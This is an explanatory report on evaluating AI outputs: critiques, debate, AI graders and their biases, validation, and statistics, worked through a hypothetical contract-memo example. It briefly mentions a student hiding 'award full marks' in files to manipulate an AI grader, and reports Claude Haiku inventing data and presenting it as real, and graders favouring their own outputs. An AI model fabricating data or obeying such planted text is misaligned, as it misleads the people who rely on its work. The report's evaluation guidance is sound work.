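In a critique, a model lists possible errors for the reviewer, who still makes the decision. Critiques can be very useful because finding an error often takes much longer than confirming it. A manager who reads "the amendment on page 31 changes this date" needs only a minute to check.

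In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 planted errors, at a cost of about $0.30 per paper. Its critiques contained 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were false. An expert can skim 50 comments on a paper and discard the bad ones, but a lay reader may not be able to tell which ones are bad.

The false comments seem to be concentrated in mathematics, where lay readers need the most help. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had a panel check the flags that AI reviewers raised on papers without planted errors. Among the leading systems, 3% of flags about general issues were clearly false, compared with 30% of flags about mathematics on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers.

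Even scientists can accept criticism they are unable to judge. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one expert marked three of Gemini's criticisms of a paper as correct while admitting to not being an expert in the method. Each time, the expert commented that the critique "seems reasonable".

Critiques can still improve judgments. After the experts in the EduPanel study saw the AI's genuine scores and reasons, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the five-point scale. But the researcher who set the correct scores had also read the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' own blind ratings, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

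Omissions are difficult for AI critics too. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of an AI checker pairs of clinical notes that differed in a single fact. When the fact was wrong or invented, the checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79 to 94% of pairs. When it was missing, they did so in only 50 to 63% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. But the two best methods still flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.2%. Managers who want a critique of a contract memo should first ask for a list of the contract's obligations, but the memo may still be incomplete even if the critique finds no problems.

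### AI debates

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a person decides which is right. The idea dates from 2018 and rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. When one model points out a flaw in the other's argument, the person may recognise it even if they could not have found it alone.

Early results on debate were mixed, according to the research review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In a 2022 study, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. Debate later worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. A 2024 study found that debate without this extra information had no consistent advantage over simply answering the question.

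Two newer experiments with people are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. However, the benefit was smaller for people who didn't already hold mainstream views, and they needed the help most.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical topics outside their expertise. Participants chose between two statements, then either read an exchange between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and then chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, which is why many of the starting scores are below 50%.

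| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one person decides | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, while the single adviser did not. But 57.6% accuracy is not much better than guessing, and even the best voting method left about a third of the answers wrong. Discussing the debate in groups added nothing. People's confidence was more informative, since judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, though these were only 28% of the total. Weaker AI models acting as judges often gained nothing, and the accuracy of one fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

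These results are too weak for managers to approve memos based on a debate. The contract example has one advantage over the experiment, because the debaters can quote the contract and the managers can open it. If one model defends 30 September and the other quotes the amendment, the manager can check the amendment instead of deciding which model argues better. The debate will not help if neither model has noticed the amendment.

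The managers could send a lawyer every memo that a critic or a debate casts doubt on. They should also send a random sample of the other memos, because otherwise they won't learn how many errors the AI has missed.

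## Using AI models as graders

An AI grader, unlike an AI critic, gives the verdict itself. For the 3,800 contracts without reference answers, lawyers would need 2,850 hours to compare every memo with its contract, at 45 minutes each. Models are far cheaper. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models marked student projects. Marking 56 projects cost $26.77 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.54 with GPT-6 Luna.

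### How an AI grader works

The evaluator sends the grader a message containing the task, the work, the criteria and the format for the verdict. The grader replies with a score or a choice, usually with reasons, and a program collects the replies. Alexander's graders received the assignment, a rubric and the project's files. They had to cite evidence for every score and explain every lost mark, and a program added up the scores. The instructions also told them to treat any text in the files that addressed a grader as part of the work. Otherwise a student could have raised a score by hiding "award full marks" in a file.

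For the contract memos, the grader would receive the contract, the memo and the rubric. It would mark each rubric item as met or not met and quote the clause that supports each verdict, so a lawyer could check the verdicts quickly.

The company can have the grader judge one memo at a time or choose the better of two. Only judging memos one at a time gives an error rate. Comparing pairs is suitable for work with no single right answer, but it makes some of the biases below worse.

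A model usually grades more accurately when it has a reference answer. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two computer-science exams that pairs of people had already marked independently. Without the reference solution, one cheap Gemini model went from marking 1.8 points too low, out of 35, to 3.3 points too high. Another model marked one of the exams more accurately without the reference, perhaps because it had penalised correct solutions that differed from it. No reference answers exist for the 3,800 contracts, so the grader has to find each deadline itself, as the memo-writing model did, and may overlook the same amendment.

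The company can also use several graders and take a majority vote. Pombal, Rei and Martins found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a panel of five models from different families was at least as accurate as its members. A panel costs more, and it cannot correct a mistake that most of its members make.

### Biases and how to test for them

Newer graders are not clearly less biased than older ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran graders through twelve bias tests and measured how many verdicts changed beyond what chance would explain. This excess averaged 8.7 per 100 verdicts for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 9.7 for the median of five graders from 2026.

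#### Order

A grader that compares two outputs may favour one because of the order in which they appear. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 21 graders pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased grader would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was 19.2 points away. Qwen's verdicts were also the most repeatable, because it kept making the same mistake. Checking only whether a grader's verdicts are repeatable will therefore miss this bias.

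The size of the effect depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points off in that study, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries depended on the order, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 changed its verdict on up to 55.6% of pairs of long texts when their order was swapped. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found such reversals mostly where the two texts were close in quality, so they damage a ranking less than you might expect from the percentages.

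An evaluator can check whether the order of the answers affects an AI grader's verdicts by running every pair in both orders and counting a win only when the verdicts agree, as King and Worthington did with their AI judge. Suppose the grader prefers the model's memo to the lawyer's in 130 of 200 pairs when the model's memo comes first, and in 90 when it comes second. If 80 pairs are in both groups, the model has 80 wins, the lawyers have 60, and 60 pairs are undecided. An evaluator who ran only the first order would have reported a 65% win rate for the model.

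The order of the criteria in a rubric can affect how a model ranks answers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing this order altered which answer ranked first in 21 to 38% of cases, even with the grader that was least biased on average. Shuffling the criteria at random for each output keeps a fixed order from favouring the same answers every time.

#### Length

AI graders used to have a serious bias toward longer answers, as on AlpacaEval, but Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders (correlations below 0.011). However, they used only one set of instructions and warn against assuming that the problem is solved. The company can test its own grader by adding true but useless details, such as the supplier's address, to some memos and checking that the verdicts stay the same.

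#### Confident tone

In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), AI graders gave confident job-interview answers an average score of 3.28 and hesitant ones 2.61. AI graders seem to penalize doubt more reliably than they reward emphasis. *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review* (2026) edited scientific papers and found that adding expressions of doubt lowered the scores from all three AI reviewers, but adding emphatic words did not reliably raise them. The effect also depends on the grader's instructions. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive shifted the probability of the outcome by 4 to 11 percentage points under ordinary instructions, and by 0 to 14 points under others.

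This bias could do harm with contracts. An AI grader might give a memo with a warning to check an amendment a lower score than one that confidently gives the manager the wrong date.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a simple test in which a model rewrites a wrong answer to sound absolutely certain, without changing the claim or adding sources, and the evaluator compares the grader's verdicts on the two versions. The company could change "the deadline appears to be 30 September" to "the deadline is unquestionably 30 September" in memos where that date is wrong.

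#### Its own or related models' text

Pombal and colleagues tested graders on criteria that a program can verify, such as "no commas", so a wrong verdict could not be a matter of taste. When an output failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. Graders showed a similar bias toward models of the same family. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. This is partly because a strong model's failures are harder to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups of similar difficulty. GPT-5 also gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 on medical conversations, measured against a panel of AI graders. Some other models, including Llama 4 Maverick, did not favor themselves there. The bias was much stronger when graders chose between two outputs.

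To test whether a grader favors its own outputs, the evaluator compares how often the grader accepts its own wrong outputs with how often it accepts wrong outputs from unrelated models. Comparing its marks with those of other graders can mislead, because a grader may be generous or strict with most models, not only itself. In Alexander's study, models gave their own final projects about 9 points more than the other graders did, but the difference ranged from 37 points more for Haiku 4.5, which is generous to most models, to 7 points less for Opus 5.5, which is strict with them. The simplest precaution is to use a grader from a different developer than the model that wrote the memos.

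#### Questions the grader cannot answer

A model that can't find a termination deadline will struggle to judge whether a memo gives the right one. Norman and colleagues compared graders' verdicts with people's preferences between chatbot answers. For harder questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, they compared the verdicts with the correct choice. The table shows agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

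| Grader | Human preferences | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The five models look almost interchangeable on preferences, but Llama 3.3 70B ranked second from last of the 21 on correctness. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so some models may do better in normal use.

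Alexander's results for Haiku 4.5 seem to be an example of this failure. Haiku often invented the data for its own projects and described it as real, which earned a zero under the rubric. Opus 5.5 gave Haiku's first attempts an average of 2%, while Haiku gave them 54%. Self-preference can't fully explain this, because Haiku also gave full marks to another model's good project after Alexander had replaced its earthquake data with random numbers. The other six graders all gave that version zero.

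The company can test for this by having the grader find the deadlines in the 200 contracts that have reference answers before it sees any memo. If it finds them in 180 contracts, the company should check how well the grader judges the memos on the other 20.

### Ranking well and scoring well

A grader can rank work in roughly the right order and still give it the wrong marks. Alexander compared the seven graders with human teaching assistants on the students' projects, using a 22-item, 100-point rubric.

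| Grader | Average difference from the assistants' marks | Average size of the error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 41.4 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 22.3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 41.0 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 13.9 | 0.69 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 27.7 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 14.0 | 0.46 |

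Correlation ignores any constant difference between two sets of marks. If a grader marked every project exactly 41 points lower than the assistants did, the correlation between their marks would still be 1. Opus 5.5 comes closest to the assistants' ranking, but it might give about 34 to a student they gave 75. Haiku's marks are nearly right on average but a poor guide to which projects are better.

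Opus is the better choice for picking prize-winning projects, but its marks can't be used as they stand with a fixed pass mark of 50. Nearly all of its error comes from marking too low, so adding about 41 points would remove much of it. Adding 6 points to Haiku's marks would help far less, because it marks some projects much too high and others much too low. The assistants may themselves have marked beginners too leniently, and the AI graders had no record of whether the students' code ran.

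*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score answers to a benchmark of 615 business-school questions against checklists based on instructors' solutions. Its scores correlated at 0.54 with those of three people with grading experience, but this figure is based on only ten answers that all three had marked, so the true correlation could be much higher or lower. They accepted 96% of the AI's scores as at least mainly right, although they often disagreed with one another about partial credit.

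Patel and colleagues also had three AI graders compare the same three models on the whole benchmark. The graders all produced the same overall ranking, but their rankings matched on only 35% of individual questions. Errors on single answers partly cancel out over hundreds of questions, so AI graders are more reliable for choosing a model than for checking a single memo.

The two computer-science exams provide the strongest evidence for AI marks, because two people marked every student's work. On the first exam, which 570 students took, the two human marks differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The best AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, was 1.64 points from the average of the two. That comparison favors the AI, since averaging cancels some of each person's error. Habibullah and colleagues therefore measured the AI's distance from each person separately, and it was still about half a point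 smaller than the distance between the two people. Claude Opus 5 did worse, with a distance more than a point larger. The researchers note that these results show how closely a grader agrees with people, not whether its marks are more correct than theirs.

### Validating a grader

Before relying on a grader, the company needs human verdicts to compare with the grader's. Reviewers must give their verdicts before they see the grader's, or they may just agree with it. Patel and colleagues had people write their own rubric and mark each answer before showing them the automated version. The company already has reference answers for 200 contracts, so its lawyers can label every error in the memos on those contracts before the grader runs.

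The company then measures the grader's catch rate for each class of error, and can reuse its 50 memos with planted errors to do so. Suppose the grader catches 29 of the 35 wrong deadlines and payment terms but only three of the 15 missing obligations, for an overall catch rate of 64%. In the 200 ordinary memos, however, 11 of the 16 wrong ones are missing an obligation. The grader catches two of those 11 and four of the other five, so it catches only 38% of the model's real errors. It also wrongly flags two of the 184 sound memos, a false alarm rate of about 1%. These figures, like the others for the company, are invented.

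A total mark can hide what a grader misses. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had averaged 95%. Invented data lowered the average to 14%, but none of the other six faults lowered it below 90%. The project still averaged 92% with a wrong main result, and Opus 5.5 gave that version the same mark as the original.

Raw agreement is a poor substitute for these rates. In the study by Norman and colleagues, graders that agreed with people on about 85% of preference pairs had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. That correction explains only part of the gap. If three verdicts were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure excludes.

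The company has to repeat the validation when the grader or the model that writes the memos changes. A new writing model may make different kinds of errors, and providers sometimes update a hosted grader without notice. Rerunning the grader on a fixed set of labelled memos every month would reveal such an update. Small differences in the marks may be noise, since Alexander found that three marks from the same grader for the same project differed by almost 4 points on average.

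A grader also needs to be validated again when its instructions change. Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble telling graders to be harsh and never to give partial credit for work that did not run. On the first exam, the preamble made 14 of 17 open models (models anyone can download and run) far less accurate, and three of them gave almost every student zero. On the second exam, it made seven of the 17 more accurate, because they had been too generous without it.

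### Combining many AI verdicts with a few human ones

Of the 200 memos, 16 were wrong, so the model has already failed the company's test. The company still wants a good estimate of the error rate so it can tell whether the next version is better. It has trustworthy labels for those 200 memos and cheap but unreliable verdicts for the other 3,800.

A method called prediction-powered inference uses both. It starts with the grader's result for the large set and adds the amount by which the grader was wrong on the labelled set:

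estimate = share flagged in the large set + (true share wrong − share flagged in the labelled set)

The grader flags 5% of the 3,800 memos. On the 200 labelled memos, it flags eight, or 4%, but 8% are wrong, so it undercounts errors by 4 percentage points. Adding this difference to the 5% gives an estimated error rate of 5 + (8 − 4) = 9%.

The grader doesn't have to be accurate, because the correction makes up for its average error, but a more accurate grader gives a more precise estimate. From the 200 labels alone, the estimated error rate would be 8%, give or take 3.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. Adding this grader's verdicts reduces the margin only to 3.4 points. If the grader had caught 14 of the 16 wrong memos, again with two false alarms, the margin would have been about 2.1 points. Without a grader, the company would have needed about 600 labelled contracts for the same margin.

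The method assumes that the 200 memos are a fair sample of the whole. They are, because the company drew the contracts at random, with the same share from each group. They would not be if the lawyers had picked instructive contracts, or if the large set contained a new type of contract. The memos and verdicts in both sets must also come from the same versions of the two models, with the same instructions. If the company had tuned the grader on the 200 memos, the grader would probably do better on them than on the rest, and the correction would be too small. The lawyers' labels also have to be right, because the method treats them as the truth.

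The catch-rate formula for human reviewers could also be applied to this data, but it assumes that the catch rate and the false alarm rate are the same in both sets. This makes it useful when the share of wrong memos differs between the sets. Here it would give about 11%, and the difference between the two estimates is well within the uncertainty from such a small sample.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the total but not individual verdicts. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of human labels to adjust each AI score, accounting for features such as length that affect AI graders and people differently. *DIAL* (2026) combines several graders with a limited number of human comparisons after correcting for order. Neither method can restore information that the grader missed. For example, if the grader doesn't notice that a memo omits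 an obligation, adjusting the score for length won't reveal the omission.

### Whether AI graders can replace experts

The case for replacing human graders with AI models is strongest where experts have already defined what a good answer is. On the exams, the best models agreed with human graders at least as closely as human graders agreed with each other, and models don't get tired. Even small models can reach this level. Habibullah and colleagues trained five of them on about 3,900 human-marked examples. After that, all five matched or beat a human grader on both exams, and harsh instructions hardly affected them any more.

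*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) reports similar success with handwritten exams in Arabic and English. On 20 papers, the AI's marks correlated at 0.97 with the instructor's and were only 0.68 points too high on a 20-point scale. The AI did worse on questions involving drawings, and it sometimes gave credit for the right keywords when the answer didn't show understanding. AlGhamdi concludes that the system can assist instructors but should not replace their judgment in borderline cases. Habibullah and colleagues also consider human oversight necessary for consequential grades.

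The main argument against replacing experts with AI graders is that experts are still needed to discover when a grader fails. Opus 5.5 marked 41 points lower than the teaching assistants, which nobody would have known without their marks. It also gave the same mark when a planted fault made the main result wrong. Without the planted faults, that mark would have looked reassuring. Alexander could not afford to test the strongest models available in late 2026. They may do better, but only a comparison with experts can establish that.

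Leaving only the doubtful cases to people saves less work than it might seem. AlGhamdi describes a 2025 study in which GPT-5 marked a calculus exam at ETH Zürich. Its agreement with human marks rose substantially when the researchers accepted only the verdicts they were highly confident in, but people then had to mark about 70% of the items.

AI graders can therefore take over much of the repetitive marking, but people still have to set the standard and check the grader against it. The company's grader misses ten of every 16 wrong memos, so it is not good enough to clear memos for managers. Its flags can still help a lawyer choose which memos to read first. Six of the eight memos it flagged in the sample were wrong. If that share holds, a lawyer who reads the 190 flagged memos in the large set will find errors in about 140 of them, compared with about 17 in 190 memos drawn at random. About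 200 wrong memos would remain among those the grader passed.

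## How many cases are needed, and what the result permits

The first version of the memo-writing model failed the company's test, with errors in 16 of 200 memos. The company rewrites the instructions and tests the new version on 200 contracts it has not used before. The lawyers find no critical errors and eight memos with a material error, so the new version passes. Passing does not show that managers can rely on 4,000 memos a year, because the company may have happened to draw contracts that the model handles unusually well. The figures are again hypothetical.

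### Confidence intervals

Material errors in eight of 200 memos make a rate of 4%, but another 200 contracts might have produced five or twelve. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for this. If the company repeated the test many times and calculated the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. The simplest calculation starts with the standard error, which measures how much the observed rate tends to vary from one sample to the next:

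standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of cases)

The standard error here is about 1.4 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 1.3% to 6.7%, or roughly 50 to 270 contracts a year.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for tests of language models, along with publishing the standard error and the number of questions next to every score. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's draft guidance from January 2026 also calls for confidence intervals or standard errors. NIST added in February that the simple interval is valid for estimating performance on similar questions in general, but is too wide for performance on the exact questions in the test. The company wants to know how well the system will handle future contracts, so the simple interval is appropriate if the test is large enough.

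Researchers disagree about how large that is. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the simple interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the formula is based.) On a benchmark with 20 questions, some intervals extended beyond 100%, and others had zero width because a model got every question right or every question wrong. In simulated tests with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

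Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. To find Wilson's interval, the evaluator calculates the standard error that each possible true rate would produce, and keeps that rate if the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it.

| Errors in 200 cases | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
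| 1 | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 8 | 1.3% to 6.7% | 2.0% to 7.7% |
| 16 | 4.2% to 11.8% | 5.0% to 12.6% |
| 100 | 43.1% to 56.9% | 43.1% to 56.9% |

The methods agree when errors are common and differ most when errors are rare, as they are in a good system. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple formula works with thousands of cases. They argue against relying on it for smaller tests because it is hard to tell in advance how many cases are enough, and the alternatives take no more effort and do no worse on large tests. That seems right, and the company has no reason to use the simple formula for its critical errors.

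A second disagreement concerns the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the test results to see how much the score varies. *BudgetBench* (2026) prefers it for comparing two systems. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow almost everywhere in simulations with 15 to 100 cases. Bowyer and colleagues had found the same problem. Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval for a single error rate and gives no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

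None of these intervals accounts for a biased grader. Arawjo also simulated studies that applied ordinary statistical tests directly to AI graders' marks on a five-point scale. By most measures of agreement, false findings were most common when the grader agreed almost perfectly with people (0.80 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). The company would have to correct a grader's verdicts with human labels before calculating an interval from them.

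### When a test finds no errors

The new version made no critical errors in 200 memos. If its true critical error rate were 1.5%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%, and higher rates would make that result less likely. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1.5%, which could still mean 60 missed deadlines a year.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n cases without an error, the upper limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume an operation is safe because no patient has yet been harmed.

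Statistical software may print a somewhat higher limit. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that its program reserves half of the 5% for the possibility that the true rate is below the interval. A rate can't be below zero, so the printed interval really gives 97.5% confidence. For 200 clean cases, this higher limit is 1.8%.

The rule also assumes that the check finds every error. This is nearly true when the company checks against its reference answers, but not when reviewers only read each memo alongside the contract. If those reviewers catch 80% of critical errors, 200 clean cases count as only 160, and the limit rises to 3/160, or about 1.9%.

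| Cases without a critical error | Limit with perfect checking | Contracts a year at that limit | Limit if reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 200 | 6.3% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 60 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 12 | 0.38% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 0.13% |
| 3,750 | 0.08% | 3 | 0.1% |

To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 clean cases with perfect checking, or about 3,750 with these reviewers. If it had found one critical error in its 200 memos, the upper limit would have been about 94 contracts a year instead of 60.

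The catch rate is also uncertain. The reviewers found 40 of 50 planted errors, which gives a Wilson interval of 67% to 89%. At 67%, the limit after 200 clean cases would be about 2.2%.

A test of 3,000 contracts would make little sense for this company, because two lawyers would need 4,500 hours to write the reference answers, while one lawyer could read a year's contracts in 3,000 hours. A supplier with hundreds of customers could spread the cost of such a test across them, but the contracts in it might differ from the company's.

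### Giving the same cases to the model and to people

When the company compared the first version of the model with paralegals, its reviewers flagged 11% of the model's memos and 8% of the paralegals'. Both sides had worked on the same 200 contracts:

| | Paralegals' memo flagged | Paralegals' memo accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memo flagged | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Model's memo accepted | 8 | 170 | 178 |
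| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The contracts on which both memos were flagged, or neither was, don't help to separate the two. The difference comes entirely from the other 22, of which 14 went against the model and eight against the paralegals. That is six contracts in 200, or 3 percentage points. To find the standard error, the company uses the number of contracts on which the verdicts differed:

standard error = √(14 + 8 − (14 − 8)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 2.3 percentage points

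The 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to 7.6 points, so the model could be slightly better than the paralegals or a good deal worse, and the test doesn't show which. For small paired tests, Arawjo recommends a different formula by Bonett and Price, which he found more dependable than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. It gives almost the same interval here, from −1.8 to 7.7.

If the model and the paralegals had each received a different 200 contracts, with the same results, the interval would have been wider, from −2.7 to 8.7 points, because one side might have had more of the difficult contracts. The company would have needed about 314 contracts for each side to match the precision of the paired test. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free", since the evaluator needs no extra cases. The gain depends on both sides tending to do worse on the same cases, as even unrelated language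 models usually do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Wang in which paired analysis was several times more powerful.

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size when that difference exists. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, the company would need about 950 contracts, assuming the verdicts again differ on 11% of them. Miller reaches a similar figure, 969 questions, for a 3-point difference between two models under somewhat different assumptions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends considering power when choosing a test. A power calculation would have shown the company beforehand that 200 contracts could reveal only a large difference between the model and the paralegals.

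### "Not shown to be worse" and "shown to be no worse"

A supplier could truthfully describe the result of the paralegal test as "no significant difference", because the interval includes zero. But as *BudgetBench* points out, such an interval doesn't establish that the two are equal or equivalent. A supplier who wanted this result could easily get it by testing on 20 contracts, since hardly any difference would be significant in so small a test.

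To show that the model is no worse, the company first has to decide how much worse would still be acceptable, which statisticians call the non-inferiority margin. Suppose the company sets it at 2 percentage points, or 80 contracts a year. The model is non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below 2 points.

| Interval for the model's rate minus the paralegals' | Conclusion with a margin of 2 points |
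|---|---|
| −1.6 to 7.6 | The test does not settle the question |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | The model is no worse by more than the margin |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | The model is worse, but acceptably so |
| 2.5 to 6.0 | The model is unacceptably worse |

The third row may look odd, but the company might well accept slightly more errors from a system that costs much less.

If the model and the paralegals were in fact equally good, the company would need about 2,160 contracts for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with this margin. With a margin of 5 points, it would need only about 345. Because of this difference, the company may be tempted to widen the margin after seeing the results, so it has to fix both the margin and the pass mark in advance.

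The company also needs separate margins for different classes of error. If a material error costs $500 on average, 80 more a year would cost $40,000, while 80 more missed deadlines at $20,000 each would cost $1.6 million.

### Why related cases count as fewer

The lawyers check about eight claims in each memo, so the company could report that it tested 1,600 claims instead of 200 memos. That would exaggerate the evidence. If the model overlooks an amendment, it may get several claims in the same memo wrong, and the second error then adds little information to the first. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases a set of related ones is worth with this formula:

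effective number = number of cases / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between cases in the same group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. With eight claims per memo and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,600 claims give as much information as 1,600 / 4.5, or about 356, independent claims.

Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was three times as large when he allowed for questions that shared a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, correct confidence intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

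Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision an evaluator loses by taking cases from only a few sources. On a school mathematics benchmark, scores on 100 problems varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The loss was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two software projects gave the same precision as about 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

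The company drew its contracts at random from the whole archive, which largely protects it from this problem. If it had saved time by taking 20 contracts from each of ten suppliers, the model's success with one supplier's standard wording could have counted as 20 successes.

Correcting for this afterwards is difficult when there are few sources. Qiu tried a common method, resampling whole software projects instead of single tasks. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 53% of the time with two projects, and never with one. Estimating the correlation from earlier results worked better. Using ten earlier systems, Qiu predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. The company can use its first test in the same way to plan the next one.

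### Variation between runs

Two runs of one model on the same cases can differ by more than the published gap between two models, as *evalci* (2026) warns.

This matters most when a job needs repeated success. Suppose managers request a new memo on a contract every quarter, and each memo has a 90% chance of being correct. If the runs are independent, the chance that all eight memos over two years are correct is 0.9⁸, or 43%. But if the model always succeeds on 90% of contracts and always fails on the rest, the chance that all eight are correct for a randomly chosen contract is 90%. Running the model once per contract would show about 90% accuracy in both cases, which is why researchers at Princeton University advise evaluators to measure reliability as well.

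Repeated runs also make a score more precise, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. Even unlimited answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For a test of 198 questions, he calculates that collecting ten answers per question from each model instead of one would lower the smallest difference the test can reliably detect between models from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

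Five runs on each of the company's 200 contracts would not count as 1,000 cases for the rule of three, because the repeated runs would provide no information about contracts the company had not tested.

Evaluators sometimes try to avoid the variation by lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Miller advises against this unless they intend to use the model at that temperature, because lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can shift its average score.

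### Choosing the best of many

Suppose the company tries 20 sets of instructions on the same 200 contracts, and each set has a true error rate of 8% of memos. On average, a set will produce 16 wrong memos. If the sets' results vary independently, the one with the fewest errors will have about nine, an apparent error rate of 4.6%. The company would think it had nearly halved its errors, but that set would return to about 8% on new contracts. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the same contracts tend to produce errors with every set.

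The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of options. Arawjo gives the example of a developer choosing among eight models and five sets of instructions with a test of only 30 cases. That makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs to compare. If all the combinations were equally good and the developer accepted a 5% risk of a false finding in each comparison, about 39 pairs would appear to differ.

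Correcting for the number of comparisons widens every interval. The Šidák procedure, which Arawjo recommends, would make the intervals for 780 comparisons about twice as wide. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that a claim about which of two models ranks higher needs both pairing and this correction.

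If the company only needs to know how good the winner is, it can avoid these corrections by keeping its tuning and test contracts separate, as before. A buyer should ask suppliers how many versions they tried before the one they advertise.

### From error rates to a decision

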